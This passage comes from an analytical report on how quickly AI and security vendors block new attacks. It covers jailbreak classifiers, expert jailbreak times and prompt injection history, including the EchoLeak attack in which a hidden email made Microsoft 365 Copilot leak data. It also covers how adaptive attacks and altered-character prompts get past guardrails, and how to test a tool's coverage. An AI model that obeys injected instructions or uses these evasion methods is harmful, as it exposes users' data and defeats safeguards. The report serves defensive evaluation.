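| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

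The clearest result is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in false refusals overstates the improvement. It compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the 2025 paper, which came from a small sample of different traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Both rates are low enough for a commercial product. By contrast, Kadali and Papalexakis tested a defence that also uses a model's internal computations, and it blocked 78% of jailbreaks but disturbed the answers to 6% of harmless prompts.

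The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system had been no better than the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage systems, but expert testers outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

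Ten months after the public demonstration, the final system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025, in a trial that recorded what it would have refused. Anthropic may have made smaller repairs in the meantime, but the fuller defence against disguised outputs took most of a year, even though the company had working examples, its own traffic to test on and full control of the product.

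### How long experts need to find a general jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack new models, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

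This figure comes from two models and applies only to certain kinds of harmful request, so a UK government announcement overgeneralizes when it describes the improvement as one "between model generations". Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, so a developer can't count on a more capable model being safer. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

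Newer results don't continue the steep rise. In 2026 the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. The institute also found such jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them. The institute expected more testing to find similar ones, so the fixes probably addressed those specific attacks more than the underlying technique.

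The research organisation FAR.AI reached a more favourable result for one version of the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. The two findings on GPT-5.6 are compatible, because OpenAI had by then repaired what the institute reported, and a test under fixed conditions may be easier to withstand than experts who can try whatever they like. The differences between providers probably matter more to customers, since some companies were still selling leading models in mid-2026 without safeguards that could withstand this test.

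Six or seven hours is also much less time than any repair in this section takes, except a string rule or a new system prompt. Strong safeguards keep out casual attackers and make an expert's attempts easier to notice, since the expert has to try many things first, but they don't give the provider weeks to prepare.

### Prompt injection from 2022 to 2025

Preamble, a US AI security company, privately told OpenAI in May 2022 that text supplied to its GPT-3 model could override an application developer's instructions. Public discussion began in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". In these early cases, the attacker typed instructions directly into the application. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead hide instructions in a web page or an email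 for the model to read later.

| Event | Date | Months since Preamble's report |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble reports the problem to OpenAI | May 2022 | 0 |
| Public discussion begins | September 2022 | 4 |
| Researchers demonstrate hidden instructions | February 2023 | 9 |
| Microsoft previews a detector, Prompt Shields | March 2024 | 22 |
| Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | January 2025 | 32 |
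| Researchers publish CaMeL | March 2025 | 34 |
| Microsoft completes its EchoLeak repair | May 2025 | 36 |

The first detector from a large vendor came 22 months after the private report, 18 months after the public discussion and 13 months after the demonstration of hidden instructions. Meta followed in July 2024 with Prompt Guard, a small classifier that anyone can download. These products scan documents and prompts for text that looks like an attack. They have the usual weakness of a guardrail, and prompt injections are harder to detect than jailbreaks about weapons, because a request for a nerve agent is suspicious wherever it appears, but "forward this to the finance team" may be normal in one email and an attack in another.

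### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past such a detector. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files to answer an employee's questions. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send confidential information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

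Microsoft already had a classifier to catch prompt injection in Copilot, but the researchers' email got past it. They then exploited weaknesses in how Copilot handled links and images to extract the information.

Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further problems came to light in May, and it completed the fix that month, about four months after the report. Aim Labs published its findings in June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

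Four months is a long time to fix a hosted product when the reporter is cooperative and has supplied a working example. The second round of problems suggests that building and testing the fix took much of that time, although Microsoft has not published a breakdown. A filter matching the text of the researchers' email would have been quick to add, but a different email could still have extracted data by the same route. The completed repair stopped EchoLeak but could not give the underlying model a reliable way to tell an employee's instructions from a stranger's.

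### Keeping instructions apart from data

Any prompt injection filter has to guess whether a piece of text is an instruction. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that filters can keep up with reworded attacks and advises developers to limit the harm an injection can do. OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

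CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, changes the design of the application so that its safety does not depend on that guess. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to read a CV and email a summary to the hiring manager. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads both the request and the CV and then decides what to do. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

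1. A model that sees only the recruiter's request writes a short program, which opens the file, extracts the applicant's experience and emails a summary to the manager.
2. Another model reads the CV and fills in the information that the program asks for. It cannot send emails or use any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks a set of rules before every action, such as a rule that applicants' details may go only to colleagues.

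If the CV contains hidden text telling the assistant to send every applicant's file to an outside address, the program has no step that does this and the model that reads the text cannot send files, however the attacker rewords the instruction. Developers prevent SQL injection in a similar way, by fixing the command before the untrusted text arrives.

CaMeL controls what an assistant does with its tools, but it does not guarantee that what the assistant writes is true. Hidden text could still cause the second model to describe a weak applicant as excellent, and the summary would then mislead the manager. CaMeL would therefore not have fully protected the recruitment firm in the invented example, where the attacker only wanted a better ranking.

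On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for assistants that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and used nearly three times as much text. Somebody also has to write the rules for each application. The design is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the program can't be complete until a model has read the untrusted text. If the system asks the user for permission in such cases, users may get into the habit of approving everything.

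The developer of each application has to build this kind of protection, which means separating the models, deciding which actions need rules and testing whether the assistant is still useful. A vendor can't ship it as a guardrail update, so the build stage starts again at every company that makes an assistant. A company can add a detector to an existing product without redesigning it, which probably explains much of the difference in speed between the two approaches.

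*Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) applies a looser form of the same idea to jailbreaks. A separate model works out what the user is really asking for and passes on only that task and the relevant context. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, five recent attacks on models that reason step by step succeeded 86% of the time on average without a defence, 62% with Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from 2024, and less than 4% with the new method. Llama Guard 3 stopped one of the attacks fairly well but missed two almost completely, so a guardrail that nobody retrains can lose coverage within a couple of years. The new method increased refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 11.4% to 12.0% on Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% on o4-mini. An attacker may also be able to fool the language model that separates out the task, whereas CaMeL relies on ordinary software for its final check.

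In late 2026, how long it takes to block a reported jailbreak depends heavily on the subject and the provider. The most careful companies have several layers of defence against requests about weapons, while others have much less protection. Companies that want an assistant to read strangers' emails or CVs can't expect an update to eliminate the risk of prompt injection. They can already limit the harm from an undetected injection, largely by restricting whether the assistant may also send messages, open other people's files or follow links without asking.

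## Testing whether a tool covers the technique or only the published example

If a product stops the published examples of a new attack but misses variants of them, counting the lag only up to the vendor's announcement makes it look too short. Suppose researchers publish five examples of a new prompt injection technique on 1 May, and a vendor releases a rule on 1 June that stops all five. The vendor can advertise a 100% detection rate and a lag of 31 days. But if attackers can get past the rule by rewording the examples, and the vendor can't stop most rewordings until 1 September, the lag for the technique is 123 days.

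*You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examines 292 public rules for security-monitoring software, which collects logs from an organisation's computers and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. The researchers re-enacted the attack that each rule describes, then looked for altered versions that did the same thing without raising an alert. They evaded 110 rules completely and 19 partly, or 44% in total. They suspected that another 51 could be evaded but could not confirm it, so the true share may be above 60%. According to the paper, two common reasons why rules miss variants are that the writer has one attack in mind and doesn't foresee the others, and that a rule matching them all would be too complex to run. Attackers can download these public rules and practise against them, so a vendor's private rules may be somewhat harder to evade.

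A buyer or researcher can check a claimed date of coverage with five tests, in this order:

| Test | What it shows about the lag | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published examples | If the tool misses them, the lag is still running | Whether variants get through |
| 2. Unseen variants | Roughly how much of the technique the tool covers on the day of the test | When that coverage began, or whether it survives an attacker who adjusts to the tool |
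| 3. Ordinary traffic | Whether customers are likely to leave the tool switched on | Whether the tool stops attacks |
| 4. Adaptive test | If the attack succeeds, the lag is still running for attackers with similar skill and access | If the attack fails, whether a better one would succeed |
| 5. The same tests after each update | Which version gained or lost coverage | How many customers run that version |

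### Published examples and unseen variants

Running the published examples against a tool is a quick check, and some tools fail it. Twelve of the 292 monitoring rules missed even the attack they were written to detect. Passing is weak evidence that a tool covers the technique, because the vendor almost certainly used the same examples to build the rule.

The unseen variants should come from a tester who understands the technique, has permission to attack the product and doesn't work for the vendor. The tester first has to confirm that each variant works on an unprotected system. Otherwise the tool gets credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard prompt injection attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so almost any tool would look excellent if tested with that attack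 on that model.

In the invented example, the tester supplies 45 working variants and the rule stops 12 of them, or 27%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 12/45, *n* is 45, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 16% to 41%, so the rule very probably misses more than half of all variants like these. Adding the five published examples would raise the rate to 17 out of 50, or 34%, but the vendor had already seen those five.

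The interval may still be too narrow. If the tester produced nine variants by each of five methods, the rule might stop nearly everything made by one method and almost nothing made by the others. The 45 variants would then provide little more information than five. Reporting the results for each method as well as the total helps. Nobody has a complete list of possible variants to sample from, so another tester could reasonably arrive at a different rate.

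Real guardrails show gaps of similar size. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91% of the public prompts but only 34% of the new ones. The margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the model's training data but cannot prove it. The new prompts were subtler than many of the public ones, so they may also have been harder.

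Variants made with old methods can still get past guardrails. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested 12 ways of altering the characters in a prompt, a kind of trick that attackers had used on other software for years. On average, altered prompt injections got past Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield 72% of the time and Meta's Prompt Guard 70% of the time. These averages understate the problem, because one of the 12 alterations got past every guardrail every time, and an attacker would choose that one. However, the researchers counted a success whenever the guardrail labelled the text harmless, and the model behind it may not always have followed the injected instructions.

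### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Of Young's 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 93%, far more than any model in the study. A high block rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also given. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most published evaluations of defences for AI agents leave out the false alarm rate.

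The test needs a large sample of traffic like the customer's own. If a tool raises no false alarms on *n* harmless files, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A test on 300 harmless CVs with no false alarms would therefore rule out only rates above 1%, and 1% is already too high for the recruitment firm described earlier. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless CVs with no false alarms.

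Some tools that block standard attacks almost completely are probably too disruptive to use. Ma and colleagues found that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced by a quarter to a half the share of ordinary tasks that an AI assistant completed. Customers who switch off such a filter are as exposed as they were before its release.

Combining tools can stop more attacks, but it may also cause more false alarms. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences under the same conditions, alone and in combination, using attacks selected from a set of 19. The best single defence cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 80% on average, and the three combinations they recommend cut it by 87% to 97%. On two newer models, the same combinations cut it by 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, while the smallest refused 1.2% and the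 unprotected models refused none. The prompts were designed to be borderline, so the rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their results are good evidence that a combination stops many known jailbreaks, but don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

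### Adaptive tests

Researchers have used adaptive tests longest on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference whose designers claimed they resisted an attacker who knew the model fully. They broke six completely and one partly. With six of these seven defences, the classifier got at most 9% of the attacked images right. With one of the two unbroken defences, a form of adversarial training, the classifier still got 47% right, and the designers' claims held up.

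Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that attackers can bypass a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, which no test can do.

By 2020, nearly all designers of defences against adversarial examples were running adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose, although almost all had already been through such a test. Often the designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. A vendor's statement that it has run an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also explains who the attackers were, what they knew and how long they tried.

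Language-model defences have done no better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table compares some of these attack success rates with those from Ma and colleagues for an assistant that runs on GPT-4o-mini.

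| Defence | Kind | Testers | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes to the prompt | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrained model | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| DataFilter | Filter | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
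| DRIFT | Limits on the assistant's actions | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker and the protected model as well as on the tool. Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time, but their attack had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict. Ma and colleagues' attack had access only to whether it had succeeded, and its success rate was 4.6% against an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

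Two designs that track where information comes from held up well in Ma and colleagues' tests. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points on the three main models, though some of the researchers who ran the tests also designed it.

The number of tries also matters. If a tool stops 95% of variants and each try is independent, an attacker with 20 tries has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting through at least once, even without learning from the failures. Human attackers do learn, and they are still hard to replace with automated attacks. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69% and people succeeded in all of them. However, more than 500 people took part in the competition, and a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

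A fair comparison also tests standard and adaptive attacks on the same cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that did well on standard tests. But the standard rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40 especially vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

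A failed attack is the hardest result to interpret, because the attack itself may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports that a published adaptive attack made no progress against most of the configurations tested. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks. This standard is frustrating for a vendor that wants to announce a date of coverage, but a looser one would reward weak testing.

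### Repeating the tests after each update

An update can make a tool much better at blocking one kind of attack but leave it largely exposed to another. Hackett and colleagues tested two versions of ProtectAI's filter, released in November 2023 and April 2024. Prompt injections with altered characters got past the older version 77% of the time and the newer one 20% of the time. With automated changes to the wording, the rate fell only from 95% to 68%. Someone who repeated only the altered-character test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

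The variants also become less useful once a vendor has seen the ones its tool missed. The vendor can train the tool on them, so they count as published examples in the next test. Gray Swan, which runs competitions to attack AI systems, keeps part of its attack data private for this reason and plans new competitions every quarter.

To date coverage from repeated tests, the tester has to decide beforehand what share of unseen variants counts as coverage, say 80%. Suppose the vendor in the invented example releases a second version on 1 August that stops 20 of 45 fresh variants, and a third on 1 September that stops 43 of another 45. The 95% interval for the third version is about 85% to 99%, so coverage began on 1 September by this standard, provided that the tool also passes the false alarm and adaptive tests. If a hosted guardrail changes without a new version number, monthly tests can date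 coverage only to within a month. If the vendor has kept its old versions, the tester can run current variants on them, much as the CloudAV researchers did with a year of McAfee's signature files.

### Whether ordinary attackers adapt

Many security professionals would object that adaptive tests assume a much stronger attacker than most tools ever meet. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security should increase the resources an attack requires, since anyone with enough resources will eventually get in. On this view, a rule that stops only the published example is still useful because it stops attackers who merely copy it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored resource limits and gave their attacks plenty of computing power, but they agree that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. In some fields, attackers also have limited access to the tool. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based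 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* notes that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query a network intrusion detector, so they have little chance to practise on it.

The best reply is that AI has made persistent, adaptive attacks easier to mount. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for published image defences to break. The best agent broke 21% of the real defences, and another broke 75% of a set simplified for teaching. Those results are from March 2025, and newer models would probably do considerably better.

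Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence it faced and needed only six rounds of revision by a rented commercial model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary software to check the model's answers. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, although guarding a few known secrets is easier than most tasks such a check could be given.

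These experiments show that adaptive attacks have become affordable, but not how many criminals use them. That probably depends on how easily an attacker can practise. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV may wait weeks for a reply and learn almost nothing from a rejection. Someone attacking a public chatbot sees the result at once, and anyone can download an open guardrail and practise on it in private. For tools that attackers can easily practise on, the adaptive result is the better guide to whether the lag has ended. For a tool that outsiders can rarely query, the rate on unseen variants is probably closer to what its users will experience.

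## Finding the stage that causes the delay

The right remedy for a long lag depends on which stage took up the time. Faster engineering can shorten a three-month build, but it does nothing for a customer who leaves a finished patch uninstalled for three months. A vendor, a customer or an outside researcher can look for the slow stage in four steps:

1. Choose one technique, one tool and one group of defenders.
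2. Find the date on which each of the six stages ended.
3. Subtract each date from the next to find the longest stage.
4. Check what people were doing during that stage, and compare it with other vendors or customers who faced the same attack.

The table applies the first three steps to the invented attack on the two recruitment firms.

| Stage | Ended | Days, first firm | Days, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
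| Notice | 23 March | 21 | 21 |
| Reproduce | 30 March | 7 | 7 |
| Build | 13 April | 14 | 14 |
| Test | 27 April | 14 | 14 |
| Release | 4 May | 7 | 7 |
| Install | 4 May or 15 June | 0 | 42 |

The longest stage was notice for the first firm and install for the second. If the guardrail company had built and tested twice as fast, both firms would have been protected 14 days sooner, but the second could have been protected 42 days sooner by switching on blocking immediately. Anyone measuring the lag to coverage has to repeat this analysis for each later version of the guardrail.

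Outsiders rarely get all six dates. For EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, they can't separate the time spent building from the time spent testing. Changelogs can also be misleading. Cloudflare first named the React flaw in a firewall rule on 3 December 2025, but the same rule had been running since 2 December under a more general description.

A long stage may contain very little work. If a report sat untouched for 30 days and an engineer then fixed the flaw in two days, the vendor probably gave it a low priority. Five failed fixes in the same 30 days would suggest a hard technical problem. If one vendor released a good defence within a week, the attack technique itself is unlikely to explain why another took three months.

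### Unnoticed attacks and unread reports

A delay at the notice stage usually means that the attack left no obvious trace or that the people who saw it told nobody. Bilge and Dumitras found zero-day attacks that had gone unnoticed for months, and faster patching would not have shortened that time.

Too many reports can also cause delay, because somebody has to read each one and try to reproduce the attack. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, a backlog forced some reporting programmes to close, including the Internet Bug Bounty and the programme for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. If a vendor closes its programme, a researcher with a real attack has to find another way to reach the engineers.

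### False alarms

Suppose a filter checks 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. This produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alarms are real.

If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

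share of alarms that are real = *at* ÷ (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the engineers would need a false alarm rate of about one in 111,000.

False positives lengthen the build stage because the first filter that catches an attack often blocks too many harmless requests to be usable. Making the filter less sensitive lets more attacks through. Anthropic had to rework the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers partly because of false positives.

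A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower filter re-examines the 10,090 flagged requests, keeps 95% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Many more false alarms will remain if the second filter tends to flag the same harmless requests as the first.

Testing takes longer too. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is below one in 111,000 takes about 333,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. The company in the example receives that many in under an hour, but somebody has to check whether the flagged requests are harmless. At five minutes each, one day's alarms from the original filter would take about 840 hours to check. Some legitimate traffic is also rare. A filter can run for three weeks without trouble and then block the monthly payroll, so the test has to run until the end of the month,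 however much computing power is available.

The same filter may become worth using when attacks increase. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, it would raise 9,000 true alarms and still about 10,000 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. A vendor may therefore hold back a working filter until attacks increase. Customers see this as a slow reaction, although the engineers finished the filter weeks earlier.

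### The risk of a bad release

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million machines. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts that at under 1% of Windows devices. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone.

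CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the format for a new kind of detection rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because the earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. One of the July rules needed a specific value there, so the software read past the end of the list of values and Windows crashed.

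CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but it did not do this for the small, frequent updates that respond to new attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Machines that had already crashed could not simply download the correction.

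The company now releases these updates in stages too. Each one goes first to a small test group, then to larger and larger ones. Engineers use a waiting period to check for crashes, slow computers and spikes in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates. Microsoft now requires gradual releases from the security companies in its partner programme (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

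Releasing an update in stages need not add much delay. Suppose a vendor sends an update to 1% of machines, to another 9% four hours later and to the rest four hours after that. The average machine waits about seven and a half hours. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had been released this way and stopped after the first group, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This works only if the first group is similar enough to the others to reveal the fault, and a fault that takes several days to appear would still reach everyone.

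How cautious a vendor has to be depends partly on how much damage an update can do. Microsoft Defender's drivers run in the core of Windows, so updates that may change them come monthly, after weeks of testing, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024). Microsoft can update Defender's detection rules several times a day because these updates affect only components outside the core, where a fault is less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft has been developing a way for other companies' security products to run outside the core too, which should let those companies release updates quickly with less risk.

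Customers notice a bad update within minutes and know which vendor to blame, but they may never learn that a product missed an attack. Vendors therefore have a stronger reason to avoid a faulty release than a late one. After its second outage in three weeks, Cloudflare announced that it was locking down changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

### The outages of November 2026

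Customers can cause outages when they install patches. In October 2026 the authorities issued an alert about serious flaws, which AI had helped to find, in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, after which some systems did not restart as expected. Several sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

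*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the NSA itself said the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since installing patches is maintenance, but they don't show whether the agency had cut its testing short. At least 17 days had passed since the alert.

Other large outages occurred in the same week, and it would be easy to blame them all on hurried patching. The stated causes differ:

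| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix whose rollout began in the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | NSA | PHP patches, according to Clayton |

The government and the companies found no evidence of an attack or of a link between the outages. Only the NSA's outage has a public connection to urgent security patches, and Microsoft had been releasing its fix for months. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that faster patching has made outages more common. The outages could still make organisations more cautious. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly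 increases the risk of downtime. An IT department that fears an outage will probably test the next patch for longer, leaving its machines exposed in the meantime.

### Who controls installation

CrowdStrike's faulty update reached 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes. A useful update could have arrived just as quickly, though few other defences spread that fast.

| What needs the defence | Who can install it | Usual time after release | Who may stay exposed |
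|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider | Minutes to hours | Customers who stay on an older version |
| Cloud-updated endpoint software | The vendor, under the customer's settings | Minutes to days | Machines that are offline or on a delayed schedule |
| Software that customers must patch | Each customer | Weeks to months | Customers who have not patched |
| An open-weight model | Whoever holds a copy | No upper limit | Users of old copies, and people whom their holders attack |
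| A device that no longer gets updates | Nobody, because no update exists | Never | The owner, until they replace or isolate it |

The best recent figures for patching come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The median time to fully resolve a flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38%. They knew attackers were using these flaws, so the delay is probably not due to ignorance of the danger.

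The 43-day figure probably understates the delay, because it presumably leaves out the flaws that organisations had not finished fixing, which were about three-quarters of the total.

Verizon offers a plausible reason for the slowdown. The median organisation had 50% more of these critical flaws to patch than in the previous year. In the full report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the researchers conclude that there are often too many flaws and too little time. The patching figures come from more than 13,000 organisations.

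*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a scanner company that supplied Verizon with data. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open in the 2025 data, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, so organisations closed about 343 million within four weeks, almost 60% more than the 216 million of the year before. The number left open still grew. Some of the growth in instances may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but Verizon's figure for the median organisation suggests that the workload did increase.

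Abbasi also reports a steady median of 9 days from detection to closure, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43 days. Most likely, Qualys counts each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as closed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is often the relevant one.

Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. The data support part of this argument, since organisations patched much more than before and the share of vulnerabilities left open still rose. But automatic repair would extend the risks of CrowdStrike's update to many more kinds of software, so it needs staged releases and a way to undo them. Removing reasons to delay patching is less risky. For example, Microsoft now offers some Windows users monthly security updates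 that don't require a restart.

Defenses are harder to update in models that people have downloaded. A company that runs one for its customers can install a new version or add a guardrail, but someone who wants help with a scam has no reason to do either, and the developer cannot recall their copy. The model may therefore never be fixed for this kind of misuse, and defenders have to stop what the person does with its answers, for instance by filtering the scam emails.

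Old routers and cameras may also stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. About 9% of the instances in Qualys's data had no prospect of being fixed soon. Some of these probably involve unsupported devices, though Abbasi does not say so.

### When waiting for attacks makes sense

Attackers never use most published flaws. The exploited flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 equal a little over 1% of the published flaws in Cogent's study. This comparison is rough, because VulnCheck's list includes older flaws and Cogent's study covers more than a year. Still, a vendor that built a defence against every flaw would waste most of its effort.

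Suppose a defence costs *C* to build and takes *D* days, and an attack would cost *L* per day until the defence was ready. If the chance of an attack is *p*, building now costs *C*, while waiting costs *p*(*C* + *DL*) on average. Building now is cheaper when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *DL*)

If the defence costs $200,000 and takes 60 days, and customers would lose $100,000 a day during an attack, starting work before an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of one is above about 3%. If the chance is 1%, waiting is better.

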